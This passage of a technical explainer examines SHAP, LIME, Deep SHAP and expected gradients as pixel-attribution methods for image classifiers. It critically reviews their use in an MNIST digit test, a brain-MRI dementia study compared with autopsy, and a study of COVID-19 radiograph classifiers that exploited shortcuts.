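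The reason is that every coalition size has the same total weight when any two players, i and j, are compared. There are C(M − 2, s − 1) coalitions of size s that contain i but not j. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) writes the weight of each coalition as 1 divided by this number, which differs from the formula above only by a constant factor. Shapley values have the same balance, because a player in a random order is equally likely to arrive in any position.

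In both calculations, the difference between the attributions of i and j is an average of the change in output when i replaces j and the other players present stay the same. On the radiograph, replacing the clear lung with the opacity raises the log-odds by 3 if no other region is present and by 5 if the marker is present. The average is 4, which is the difference between their attributions of +3 and −1. These differences and the fixed total together determine every attribution.

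The first version of Lundberg and Lee's paper had no general proof of their result. They had checked it by computer for up to ten players and tested it on thousands of random models with more players. In the published version, they refer to a proof in the supplement and note that they had since found a parallel result in econometrics. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, credit the theorem to that earlier work by Charnes and colleagues (1988).

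### What LIME's weights give instead

LIME also fits a linear model to masked images. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) divide an image into superpixels, grey some of them out and record the probability of a class. They then select a limited number of superpixels and fit the regression using only those. Each masked image has weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance, so nearly empty images have little effect on the fit. The regression need not match the classifier's output for the original image.

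Suppose the weight halves with each region missing from the constructed radiograph, as it does in LIME's kernel for one choice of σ. An ordinary weighted regression on all eight log-odds then gives +3.33 for the opacity, +2.33 for the marker and −1 for the clear lung, with an intercept of −2.89. The three attributions add up to 4.67 instead of 4, and the regression predicts log-odds of 1.78 instead of 2 for the complete radiograph. A narrower kernel moves the attributions towards 4, 3 and −1, the scores for removing each region on its own from the complete radiograph.

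The choice of kernel can also change an attribution's sign. Fever's Shapley value in the sickness score is +1, but the halving weights give −0.33. Lundberg and Lee saw such reversals in their 2016 paper when they used LIME's kernel on a decision tree with ten inputs. The negative value has some basis, because removing one symptom from a patient who has both does raise the score, and LIME's kernel concentrates on such small changes. But it will mislead a reader who expects the attributions to account for the whole score.

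### People dividing credit

Lundberg and Lee used the sickness score in their study of human judgement because LIME and SHAP divide it differently. Their second game, about three men who win money together, was a test for DeepLIFT. The men answer 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, and together they win $1 for each correct answer in the best score, or $5. Under the Shapley value, the two men who could each have earned the first $4 split it equally, and the best player gets the last dollar, so the shares are $3, $2 and $0.

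The study assumed that a good explanation agrees with people who understand the model. An anonymous reviewer of Lundberg and Lee's paper objected that the cases "have been chosen to favor SHAP" and offered a counterexample. A CNN filter outputs zero when nothing in the input matches its pattern, and a person might then give every pixel zero credit. SHAP may give positive values to the pixels that resemble the pattern and negative values to the rest, even if the input is random noise. The reviewer later wrote that the revisions had dealt with the concerns, but the example still applies to image maps, since CNNs consist largely of such filters. Participants also knew the complete rule of each game, but nobody can state the rule a CNN uses to recognise an eight. Their answers therefore support a way of dividing credit but do not show that any pixel map is accurate.

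### Fifty thousand samples for one digit

According to *RelShap* (2026), Kernel SHAP software runs every coalition if the budget allows, which for three regions takes only six runs besides the empty and complete images. Single pixels form too many coalitions to run them all, so the software draws them at random. If it draws them in proportion to their weights, about half of the draws for a 784-pixel image keep at most 20 pixels or remove at most 20.

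Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples for each explanation. The default in Seldon's *KernelSHAP* is twice the number of players plus 2,048, or 3,616 for 784 pixels. In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2020) point out that the original method provided no advice on the number of samples and no error bars. They repeated an explanation of one income prediction 250 times and found that nearly all the error was random rather than systematic. They also found evidence that the variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so halving the typical error takes four times as many. On that basis, the typical error with 3,616 samples would be nearly four times as large as with 50,000.

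Covert and Lee reduced the scatter by pairing each coalition with its complement, the image in which only the other pixels are present. *PolySHAP* proves that pairing gives the same estimates as a larger regression with a term for every pair of pixels, without having to fit that regression. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* explains that pairing helps because Shapley values depend only on the difference in output between each coalition and its complement, and pairing separates this difference from the rest of the output.

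Another improvement is to draw all coalition sizes equally often. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) reports that this method, Leverage SHAP, was consistently more accurate than SHAP's own optimised version of Kernel SHAP. The gain was especially large when there were few samples relative to the number of players, as in a pixel map. But the evidence for these newer methods comes mostly from smaller problems. The main benchmark in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* has eight tasks with 14 to 101 players and about 100 runs per player. At that rate, 784 pixels would take about 78,400 runs, more than Lundberg and Lee used.

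Most users avoid the problem by using fewer players. DIANNA's *Model Interpretation for Pretrained Binary MNIST Model using KernelSHAP* calls using single pixels inefficient, even for digits, and requests about 200 superpixels with 1,000 samples. Kernel SHAP also takes a lot of computation for a vision transformer, where the players are patches.

### Turning an eight into a three

Lundberg and Lee took both their digit test and the trained network from Shrikumar and colleagues. The network has two convolutional layers and two dense layers, followed by a ten-way softmax. The test starts with an image of an eight. An attribution method scores every pixel for the class "eight" and for the class "three", and the experimenter subtracts the second score from the first. The pixels with the largest differences should be those that make the image an eight instead of a three, such as the strokes that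 close the loops on the left.

The experimenter then erases up to 157 pixels, a fifth of the image, starting with the one with the largest difference, and measures the change in the log-odds of three against eight. For a softmax, these log-odds equal the logit for three minus the logit for eight. A larger change counts as evidence of a better explanation.

Lundberg and Lee compared Kernel SHAP with LIME and two versions of DeepLIFT, the forerunner of Deep SHAP. The two versions differ in how they handle inputs that counteract each other. If a small network computes the smaller of two numbers, with a reference of zero for both, the original version gives all the credit to one of them. The newer version evaluates positive and negative influences in both orders, as a Shapley value for two players would, and splits the credit equally. It should therefore be closer to the Shapley values than the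 original, which makes it a useful comparison.

Lundberg and Lee left LIME out of the digit test in their submitted paper, arguing that its superpixels didn't suit the task. A reviewer replied that they could have changed the kernel in their own method. In the published version, LIME uses single pixels within the digit and the same 50,000 samples as Kernel SHAP. Lundberg and Lee report that, over 20 random images, the methods that came closer to Shapley values changed the log-odds more.

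### How much the digit test proves

The sample is small, with only 20 images of one digit, all changed into the same other digit. A likely reason is the amount of computation, since 20 explanations with 50,000 samples each take a million runs of the network. DeepLIFT needs one backward pass per explanation, and Shrikumar and colleagues tested it on 1,000 images. Their larger test also favoured the newer DeepLIFT over the original rule, which supports the general pattern but gives no evidence about Kernel SHAP or LIME.

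The four methods didn't explain the same output. Both versions of DeepLIFT explained logits minus their average over the ten classes. That average cancels when the experimenter subtracts the scores for three from the scores for eight, so DeepLIFT explained exactly the quantity that the test measured. Kernel SHAP and LIME explained the model's output probability, which hardly changes when it is near 1. Comparing Kernel SHAP with LIME is fair in this respect, but comparing either with DeepLIFT mixes the effect of the method with the effect of explaining probabilities instead of logits.

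The published plot's axis for the change in log-odds is labelled from 20 to 60. A change of 20 can turn odds of 22,000 to 1 in favour of an eight into odds of 22,000 to 1 in favour of a three. Much of the difference between methods may therefore be in how much further the log-odds moved after the classification had already switched from eight to three.

Erasing a stroke is also an unusually clean way to remove information. MNIST digits are white on a black background, so a blackened pixel looks like background, and an eight without its left-hand strokes looks like a handwritten three. A radiograph has no neutral pixel value, and blackening a patch of lung produces an image unlike any patient's.

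A more basic problem is that the test measures only how much the erasures change the log-odds. A program could try thousands of erasures, keep the set that changed the log-odds most, and score very well without attributing anything to any pixel. The score also depends only on which pixels a method selects, so doubling every attribution would not change it, even though the attributions would then add up to twice the difference they are supposed to explain. Researchers have since used deletion tests of this kind widely, including on medical images.

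Erasure can't test the blank parts of an image. Their attributions are zero with a black reference but can be large with real digits as references. *Exploring SHAP explanations for image classification* uses the faster Deep SHAP to map two eights this way for a network with 97% accuracy. In these maps, the empty space inside the upper loop and on both sides of the waist appears important for recognising an eight. Checking this would require drawing new strokes in those spaces and running the network again.

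## Brain MRI and dementia: Deep SHAP compared with autopsy

A brain MRI scan contains millions of voxels, the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels, far too many for Kernel SHAP's random masking. Deep SHAP can attribute an output to all of them because it needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network for each reference scan. *Multimodal deep learning for Alzheimer’s disease dementia assessment* (Qiu, Miller and colleagues, 2022) used Deep SHAP to map a CNN's dementia scores onto the brain, then compared the maps with autopsy findings.

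The study drew on eight cohorts with 8,916 participants, of whom 4,550 had normal cognition, 2,412 had mild cognitive impairment, 1,606 had Alzheimer's dementia and 348 had dementia from other causes. Qiu and colleagues trained the CNN on the largest cohort, 4,822 people from the US National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center (NACC), and tested it on held-out NACC participants and the other seven cohorts. They first removed the skull from each scan and aligned the brain to a standard template, so that a given voxel lies in roughly the same place in every brain.

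### Two outputs on two scales

The CNN has one set of convolutional blocks, which feeds two separate sets of final layers. The first set produces the DEMO score, a number for cognitive status where 0 means normal cognition, 1 mild impairment and 2 dementia. The second produces the ALZ score, the probability that a person with dementia has Alzheimer's disease rather than another type of dementia.

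On held-out NACC scans, the CNN separated dementia from the other two states with an area under the curve of 0.869, which is the chance that it ranks a random person with dementia above a random person without it. The area was lower for separating Alzheimer's from other dementias, at 0.766 on the NACC scans and 0.694 in OASIS, one of the outside cohorts.

The network learned the DEMO score by regression, so the score is not a logit and its attributions are in points on the scale from 0 to 2. An attribution of +0.3 adds 0.3 points to the score instead of multiplying the odds. The references were training scans, and the average label in NACC is 0.71. If the base value is close to that average, the attributions must add up to about +1.3 for a scan that scores 2 and about −0.7 for a scan that scores 0.

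Qiu and colleagues don't state in their methods whether they explained the ALZ score in log-odds or after converting it to a probability. About 84% of NACC's dementia cases had Alzheimer's. From a base probability of 0.84, all the evidence for Alzheimer's could add at most 0.16, while the evidence against it could subtract up to 0.84. Log-odds have no such limits. On either scale, red in an ALZ map indicates Alzheimer's as opposed to another dementia, not as opposed to a healthy brain.

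### From activations to attributions

Deep SHAP combines Shapley values with DeepLIFT, and works as follows:

1. Run the patient's scan and a reference scan through the network, and record the activation of every unit for both.
2. For each operation, compute a multiplier, which is the change in its output between the two scans divided by the change in its input.
3. Work backward from the final output, multiplying the multipliers along each path and adding up the paths that lead to the same voxel.
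4. Multiply each voxel's total multiplier by the difference between its brightness in the scan and in the reference.
5. Repeat with other references and average the results.

One example is a unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂. It computes 2x₁ − x₂ − 1, replaces a negative result with zero (a step called ReLU), and passes the result to the network's output with a weight of 0.5.

| | x₁ | x₂ | Before ReLU | After ReLU | Output |
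|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Scan | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |

The input to the ReLU rises by 4 and its output by 3, so its multiplier is 3/4. The total multiplier for x₁ is 2 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.75, and for x₂ it is −1 × 0.75 × 0.5 = −0.375. Multiplying these by the differences of 3 and 2 gives attributions of +2.25 and −0.75, which add up to the change of 1.5.

Multiplying the ordinary gradients by the differences gives the wrong total. The ReLU has a slope of 1 at the scan's values, so the products are +3 and −1, which add up to 2. This is too high because the first part of the rise only brought the unit up to its threshold.

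A second reference, with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, has an output of 1 and gives attributions of +1 and −0.5. Averaging over both references gives attributions of +1.625 and −0.625 and a base value of 0.5, which again add up to 1.5. SHAP's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 references. Computation grows in proportion to the number of references, while the typical error in the base value shrinks only with the square root of that number.

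### Where Deep SHAP departs from Shapley values

The exact Shapley values for the first reference are +2 and −0.5, while Deep SHAP gives +2.25 and −0.75. If x₁ changes first, it raises the output by 2.5 and x₂ then lowers it by 1. If x₂ changes first, the unit stays below its threshold, so x₂ contributes nothing and x₁ adds 1.5. Deep SHAP applies one average slope to both inputs instead of evaluating these two orders, a step Lundberg and Lee call a linear approximation. With the second reference, the unit stays above its threshold for every combination of inputs, so Deep SHAP's attributions are exact.

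In a deep network, such errors can arise at any unit whose threshold lies between the values that different combinations of voxels would produce. Deep SHAP runs the network only on complete scans, but the Shapley values it approximates depend on the outputs the network would give for composites of two brains.

The newer DeepLIFT rule, which did well in the digit test of turning an eight into a three, gives the exact values for this unit, but SHAP's software may not use it. An older copy of the TensorFlow version, *deep_tf.py*, contains a note that the package does not apply this rule to ReLU units, so the digit test is weak evidence for maps made with that code.

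The software also departs from the theory for max pooling. According to SHAP's project page, it uses Shapley equations for operations such as the maximum. The code in *deep_tf.py* does so for the larger of two numbers, but its rule for pooling layers assigns the whole change to a single position. For the three men who win $5 together, with a reference of zero, the pooling rule would give the best player all $5 instead of his Shapley share of $3.

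### Supported layers and failed additivity checks

Non-linear operations need a special rule, but linear ones such as convolution do not, because their ordinary gradient is already the correct multiplier. If the software has no rule for a non-linear operation, it typically falls back on the gradient, and the attributions may no longer add up to the change in output.

The SHAP library's Deep SHAP explainer supports the usual components of a CNN. SHAP's *PyTorch Deep Explainer MNIST example* applies it to a network with convolution, max pooling, ReLU, dropout and fully connected layers. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) list later PyTorch additions, including batch normalisation and leaky ReLU in 2019, SELU in 2024, and the Identity and Flatten layers in 2025.

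Besides attention, vision transformers normally contain layer normalisation, which rescales each patch's list of numbers, and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. There is no mention of a Deep SHAP rule for any of the three in the release notes up to version 0.52.0 (May 2026). The only change to this explainer in the notes for the first 0.53.0 release candidate is the removal of outdated TensorFlow warnings. The transformer support that SHAP announced in 2021 was for its text explainer.

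GELU is the easiest of these to add because it has one input and one output, and the DeepLIFT code in Captum, a separate PyTorch library, already handles it. Attention is harder because it multiplies quantities that both depend on the image. The older TensorFlow code has a rule for ordinary matrix products but none for the batched products that attention uses. SHAP's PyTorch explainer attaches its rules to layer objects, so it misses operations called as plain functions, which are common in attention code.

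Falling back on gradients is particularly risky here. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) identify attention heads and layer normalisation as the main reasons gradients do not reliably show what each input contributes to a transformer's prediction. Deep SHAP is therefore a poor choice for a vision transformer without extra rules.

SHAP's additivity check, an automatic test of local accuracy, can reveal such problems. The older TensorFlow code stops with an error if the attributions miss the correct total by 0.01 or more. The error message lists two possible causes, a rounding error or an operation that the software doesn't fully support.

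tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, a tutorial for software that explains models of DNA, shows how large the effect of one missing rule can be. With 20 references, the gaps ranged from 0.66 to 1.40. After the developer registered the missing non-linear layer, they shrank to about one ten-millionth.

A mismatch can also come from the check itself. In the same tutorial, Captum reported gaps of 2.3 to 3.8 for attributions that matched tangermeme's correct ones, because it ran the check after a further adjustment specific to DNA. A failed check therefore means the map is unusable until someone finds the cause, and switching the check off only hides the message.

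The attributions in the ReLU example would pass the check even though both are wrong. The fixed tolerance can also be too loose. If a scan's probability differs from the base value by only 0.008, a blank map would pass.

Qiu and colleagues built their CNN in PyTorch and published in June 2022, before SHAP added the check to its PyTorch explainer in October 2023. The main text of their article does not report a figure for the gap between the attributions and the output.

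### Maps from inside the network

Qiu and colleagues computed attributions for the CNN's input voxels and for the activations entering its internal layers. The article's average brain maps and its comparison with autopsy both use attributions for the activations entering the second convolutional block.

Each activation at that point summarises a small neighbourhood of voxels. An internal map shows where the second block received information that affected the score, but not which voxels in the neighbourhood supplied it. It also explains only the part of the network after the first block.

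To display the result on a brain, Qiu and colleagues gave each voxel the value of the nearest point in the internal grid. This copying can break local accuracy. If the grid is half as fine as the scan in each direction, every value appears in eight voxels, and the voxels add up to eight times the change in output. Copying has little effect on regional averages, but a reader can't recover the score by adding up the displayed voxels. Qiu and colleagues report that maps from different layers looked very similar, but they give no measure of the similarity.

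In the average maps, the hippocampus, a structure essential for memory, had negative values in people with normal cognition and positive values in people with dementia. In the ALZ maps, its values were positive for Alzheimer's and negative for other dementias. This contrast is partly arithmetic, because a group's attributions must have a negative total if it scores below the base value and a positive total if it scores above. But the arithmetic doesn't determine where the sign changes, so it is informative that it changed in the hippocampus, where Alzheimer's is known to cause damage.

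### The comparison with autopsy

Autopsy reports were available for 110 participants who had an MRI within two years of death: 74 from NACC, 25 from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative and 11 from the Framingham Heart Study. Qiu and colleagues had set the NACC group aside before training. Pathologists had graded three signs of Alzheimer's: amyloid deposits, tangles of tau protein inside neurons, and neuritic plaques, which are amyloid deposits surrounded by damaged nerve fibres.

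The article's most precise statistics concern the DEMO score rather than the maps. For each sign, Qiu and colleagues divided participants into four grades of severity and tested whether average DEMO scores differed between grades. The numbers of people and shares of variance below follow from their F statistics.

| Sign at autopsy | People | F | p | Variance in DEMO score explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
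| Amyloid deposits | 55 | 3.67 | 0.018 | 18% |
| Tau tangles | 106 | 11.53 | 0.0000014 | 25% |
| Neuritic plaques | 107 | 4.92 | 0.003 | 13% |

All three tests support the CNN as a measure of disease. They would have given the same results if nobody had drawn a map.

Only the 36 participants from the two smaller groups had grades for separate brain regions, which are needed to test the maps. For these regions, Qiu and colleagues calculated Spearman correlations, which compare rankings, between the SHAP values for the DEMO score and the severity of each sign. They describe the agreement as moderate to high and strongest in the temporal lobe, amygdala, hippocampus and parahippocampal gyrus, all areas that Alzheimer's affects. They show the coefficients only as colours in a heat map.

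With 36 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.33 to be significant at the 5% level. Three signs in six regions would make 18 correlations, of which about one would be significant by chance. The pattern across regions is more persuasive than any single coefficient, but the sample is too small to establish it firmly.

In a second comparison, seven neuroradiologists graded the shrinkage of brain regions from 0 to 4 in 50 living patients with dementia. Their grades correlated significantly with the average SHAP values of the same regions. This comparison is more direct than the one with autopsy, because the MRI scans in the study show the shape and size of brain structures but not the microscopic lesions that pathologists count.

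### Agreement with the disease and agreement with the model

A map can match the anatomy of a disease without showing how the model reached its output. For example, a drawing that marked the hippocampus and temporal lobes in red for every patient would match the typical anatomy of Alzheimer's but contain no information about the CNN.

Correlations across patients are harder to get from an uninformative method, but local accuracy makes some of them almost inevitable. If a method ignored the CNN's workings and spread each person's difference from the base value evenly over the brain, every region's attribution would still rise with the DEMO score. Since DEMO scores also rise with disease severity, attributions would correlate with lesions in any region where lesions increase as the disease advances. The correlations could even be strongest in the temporal lobe, if lesions there followed overall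 severity most closely.

A better test would be whether a region's attributions predict its own lesions after adjusting for the DEMO score, or at least predict them better than they predict lesions in other regions. The main text includes no such analysis.

A SHAP map can also show accurately what the model uses and still not match the autopsy findings. If a CNN recognised dementia from a scanner artefact at the edge of the image, an accurate map would mark that edge. Its poor correlation with autopsy would then be a reason to distrust the CNN rather than the map.

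Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that image models can rely on spurious signals, and argue that the links to shrinkage and lesions tie their results to the gold standard of diagnosis. The argument is sound if the maps are already known to reflect the CNN, because agreement with autopsy then shows that the CNN draws on diseased tissue. They also looked for spurious signals more directly, and found almost no association in NACC between diagnosis and scanner make or research centre. This makes those two shortcuts less likely but doesn't test the maps either.

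The evidence from autopsy also applies only to the CNN. The study's most accurate system was a fusion model, which passes the CNN's two scores to a second classifier along with clinical data such as memory tests. On 100 cases with four possible diagnoses, the fusion model was correct 56% of the time, about as often as neurologists, compared with 41% for the CNN alone. The ALZ score was the fusion model's most important input for identifying Alzheimer's, but the DEMO score ranked only third for cognitive status. The brain maps don't show what the clinical data contributed. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022) have since generalised Deep SHAP to pass attributions back through a series of models, a method that could trace the fusion model's diagnosis back to the voxels.

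Testing whether the maps reflect how the CNN computes its score requires changing the scan or the network, for instance by replacing the hippocampus with reference tissue and measuring how far the DEMO score falls. Qiu and colleagues report no such experiment in the main text.

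## COVID-19 chest radiographs: expected gradients and the choice of reference images

Researchers can check whether a map reflects what a classifier uses by editing the marked part of an image and measuring how much the output changes. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee tested CNNs that detect COVID-19 on chest radiographs this way in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021). Their maps, computed with expected gradients, marked text labels and shoulders as well as lungs, and editing the labels and shoulders changed the log-odds by 5 to 14.

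### Half the performance lost at other hospitals

Many early COVID-19 classifiers were trained on positive radiographs from one source and negative radiographs from another. Any difference between the two sources separates the classes perfectly, even if it has nothing to do with disease. DeGrave and colleagues copied this design in their first dataset. The positives came from GitHub-COVID, a collection of 408 radiographs taken from journal figures and websites, 312 of them showing patients with COVID-19. The negatives were 112,120 radiographs from a single US hospital.

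In the second dataset, the 1,596 positive radiographs came from several hospitals, while the 96,270 negative ones came from a single hospital and were taken over a different period. The dataset still looked fairer than the first because all its images came from the Valencia region of Spain.

The main classifier was a DenseNet-121, the architecture that *CheXNet* used for pneumonia. It had one output for COVID-19 and 14 for other findings. The training loss treated each output as a separate yes-or-no question, so the COVID-19 logit equals the log-odds. DeGrave and colleagues tested each classifier on new images from its own dataset and on images from the other dataset.

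| Training data | Area under the curve, same dataset | Area under the curve, other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| US negatives, GitHub-COVID positives | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia negatives and positives | 0.995 | 0.70 |

Guessing gives an area of 0.5, so the first classifier lost about 47% of its advantage over chance and the second about 60%. Simpler networks and a network with a single output had the same problem. The gap also remained when the team counted a Valencia radiograph as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on it. Shortcuts were therefore the most likely explanation, but the team couldn't identify them from the test scores.

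### Gradients between two images

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, introduced expected gradients. The method works as follows:

1. Draw a reference image x′ at random from a chosen set.
2. Draw a random number α between 0 and 1, and blend the two images so that every pixel is a fraction α of the way from the reference to the patient's image x.
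3. Compute the gradient of the log-odds at this blend. One backward pass through the network gives it for every pixel.
4. Multiply each pixel's gradient by the difference in brightness between the patient's image and the reference.
5. Repeat with new references and new values of α, and average the results.

As a formula, with f for the log-odds and E for the average over random draws,

φᵢ = E[ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ].

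With a single fixed reference, expected gradients is the same as integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced. Integrated gradients computes the gradient at 20 to 300 points on the line from the reference to the image. Repeating that for hundreds of references would be slow, so expected gradients computes it at one random point on each line.

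Sundararajan and colleagues use a one-variable function to show why the gradient at the image itself isn't enough for attribution. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a map based on that gradient alone would attribute nothing to x, although the output is 1 higher than at a reference of 0. Between 0 and 2, the gradient averages 0.5, since it is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. Multiplying this average by the difference of 2 between the input and the reference gives the correct attribution of 1.

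In this example a single random draw gives either 2 or 0, and the average approaches 1 over many draws. The SHAP library implements expected gradients as GradientExplainer, which uses 200 draws by default. The typical error here would then be 0.07. Unless the number of draws is large, the attributions add up only approximately to the difference between the patient's log-odds and the average log-odds of the references. A large gap is a sign that the user took too few draws. This check doesn't work with Kernel SHAP, because its attributions always add up to the correct total.

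Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with integrated gradients on 18 measures, using synthetic data with correlated features. Expected gradients scored higher on 17, usually by a small margin, such as 3.73 against 3.67. The reported p-value of 0.00007 depends on the 18 measures being independent, but they overlap heavily. The results support a small advantage for expected gradients, but the comparison involved no images.

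Expected gradients needs no special rules for particular layers, so it works with any network that has gradients, including a vision transformer.

### How close expected gradients comes to Shapley values

SHAP's documentation describes integrated gradients as "a bit different from SHAP values". The two methods evaluate the network on different images. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) notes that, with one reference, Shapley values depend only on the corners of the cube between the reference and the input. For a radiograph, each corner is a composite in which every pixel comes entirely from the patient or entirely from the reference. Expected gradients uses blends, in which every pixel has moved the same fraction of the way from the reference to the patient's image.

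The two are related through a game in which each player is a small step in one pixel's value. Suppose each pixel's change from reference to patient is divided into 1,000 such steps. When all the steps are taken in random order, the pixels advance at nearly the same rate, so the image stays close to a blend of the reference and patient images. As the steps become smaller, the total credit for a pixel's steps approaches its integrated gradient. Game theorists call this limit the Aumann–Shapley value, after a 1974 book by Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley.

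The two methods give identical results for some functions. If the output is the product of two inputs that both rise from 0 to 1, both methods assign one half to each input. They also agree for any sum of products in which no input appears twice in the same product.

ReLU and max pooling make integrated gradients and the Shapley value disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with values of 1 and 3 and a reference of zero for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, because it is the smaller one along the whole line from the reference to the actual values. The Shapley value gives each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

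The same kind of error occurs with the ReLU unit from the discussion of Deep SHAP. Along the line from the first reference to the scan, the unit is off for the first quarter and on for the rest. Integrated gradients therefore gives +2.25 and −0.75, as Deep SHAP did, while the Shapley values are +2 and −0.5. In deeper networks the two approximations can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues show that DeepLIFT can give different attributions for two networks that have the same output for every input, which can't happen with integrated gradients.

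Captum's documentation for *GradientShap*, a variant that also adds noise to the image, states that averaged gradients approximate SHAP values if the features are independent and the explanation model is linear. Pixels in a radiograph are not independent, and the linearity assumption is not guaranteed to hold for a CNN.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, distinguish several versions of the Shapley value that researchers often treat as one. The version closest to expected gradients uses the marginal value function and gives zero attribution to any feature the model does not use. The version with the conditional value function can give such features non-zero attributions, as it did for the seven unused inputs in a ten-input linear model of diabetes.

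Expected gradients also assigns zero to a pixel that doesn't affect the log-odds, because the gradient for that pixel is zero everywhere. This makes it suitable for finding shortcuts. If a text label has a non-zero attribution, the log-odds must depend on the label somewhere between the references and the patient's image.

DeGrave and colleagues also write that the method is guaranteed to give importance to important pixels. This is true when the image and the reference differ in only one pixel, but not in general. In the example with inputs of 1 and 3, the larger input receives no importance, even though setting it to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0. A pixel that matches its reference also receives no importance, however much the network depends on it.

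Sundararajan and colleagues argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its kind to satisfy a set of reasonable requirements, but this claim, like the one made for SHAP, has needed correction. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that other researchers have since found counterexamples, and proves uniqueness under four different sets of requirements.

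### Markers, edges and shoulders

The COVID-19 maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, so the classifiers may have used some real signs of disease. The maps frequently highlighted laterality markers as well, which are the letters or words that label a patient's left or right side. The style of these markers differed between the positive and negative sources. The maps also highlighted arrows and other annotations, which appeared only in GitHub-COVID.

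The maps also marked the image edges, the diaphragm, the outline of the heart and the shoulders. On one positive radiograph they marked the bottom corners, outside the lungs, most strongly, and on another they marked only the diaphragm. Radiologists don't routinely look for COVID-19 in these places. DeGrave and colleagues suggest that the classifiers were detecting how the patient stood and from which side the X-rays entered the body. In the Valencia dataset, the X-rays entered from the front in 58% of positive radiographs but only 5% of negative ones.

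The published colour scale runs from the 0th to the 99th percentile of pixel importance. Like the colour scale in SHAP's plots, it adapts to each image and so hides the size of the attributions. It also has no visible zero to separate pixels that raise the log-odds from pixels that lower them. The maps could therefore suggest where to look for a shortcut, but not show how much it mattered.

DeGrave and colleagues first checked the maps with a deletion test on 100 radiographs that the classifier had scored as negative. They replaced the 10% of pixels with the largest attributions with pixels from an average COVID-positive image. In their plots, this raised the log-odds more than replacing randomly chosen pixels did, although one sentence in the supplement gives the opposite direction. Doing better than random pixels is an easy standard for a map to meet, and the test couldn't show whether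 the classifier relied on the lungs or on a marker in the radiograph.

### Swapped markers and moved shoulders

DeGrave and colleagues also tested more specific features by editing the radiographs directly. They swapped the laterality markers between one positive and one negative radiograph and ran the classifier again. They also copied the shoulders of a negative radiograph to its top corners, where shoulders tend to appear in the positive images. As a control, they repeated each edit with 1,000 random patches of the same size.

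| Edit | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Change | Effect on the odds | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative image's marker on the positive image | 10.00 | 4.37 | −5.63 | Divided by 279 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Positive image's marker on the negative image | −13.86 | −0.01 | +13.85 | Multiplied by 1.04 million | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders moved up on a negative image | −11.24 | −4.77 | +6.47 | Multiplied by 645 | 4 of 1,000 |
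| Shoulders moved up on another negative image | −8.75 | −3.33 | +5.42 | Multiplied by 226 | 6 of 1,000 |

The counts in the last column are calculated from the published p-values. Each p-value equals (n + 1)/1,001, where n is the number of random patches with a larger effect. For the first shoulder edit, the caption gives a change of +6.57, which would multiply the odds by 713, but the printed outputs differ by 6.47.

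The same edits look very different in probabilities. The swapped marker lowered the positive image's probability only from 0.99995 to 0.988, but it raised the negative image's probability from about one in a million to almost exactly one half. Moving the shoulders in the first negative image raised its probability from 0.00001 to 0.008. With a cut-off of 0.5, none of the four edits would have changed a diagnosis. But only 0.3% of the images in the first dataset were positive, so a practical cut-off might be far lower.

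Each change measures the effect of a single replacement with the rest of the radiograph in place, so it isn't a SHAP value. Covering the marker in the constructed example was the same kind of measurement, and there the effect was 3 while the attribution was 2. The replacements also use a marker or a pair of shoulders from a particular place, while the maps average over many references. An accurate map could therefore still give the marker a total quite different from 5.63.

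DeGrave and colleagues also swapped markers that the maps had not highlighted, on another pair of radiographs. The log-odds changed by only 0.01 for the negative image and 0.09 for the positive one, no more than with random patches. This is the best evidence that the maps reflected the classifier, because of the two pairs of markers, they highlighted only the pair that influenced the output. If the maps had simply highlighted sharp, bright letters, they would have highlighted both pairs.

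However, the evidence covers only a handful of images. The comparison with 1,000 random patches shows that an edit's effect was unusual for that radiograph, but doesn't show whether the same edit would have a similar effect on other patients' radiographs. Pasting a patch also leaves unnatural borders, though the random patches should have had the same problem.

### Turning negative radiographs into positive ones

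As a second check, DeGrave and colleagues used a method called CycleGAN to train two image generators. One turns COVID-negative radiographs into images that resemble the positive ones, and the other does the reverse. Two further networks learn to distinguish the generated images from real ones, which pushes the generators to reproduce whatever separates the two groups. Training also penalizes the generators if converting an image and then converting it back fails to recover the original, which discourages changes unrelated to the difference between the groups.

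The generators increased or decreased the opacity of both lungs, as a radiologist would expect for COVID-19. They also added or removed laterality markers and annotations, and changed the brightness of the image borders. These are largely the same features that the maps had highlighted, although the generators did not use the classifier or its gradients.

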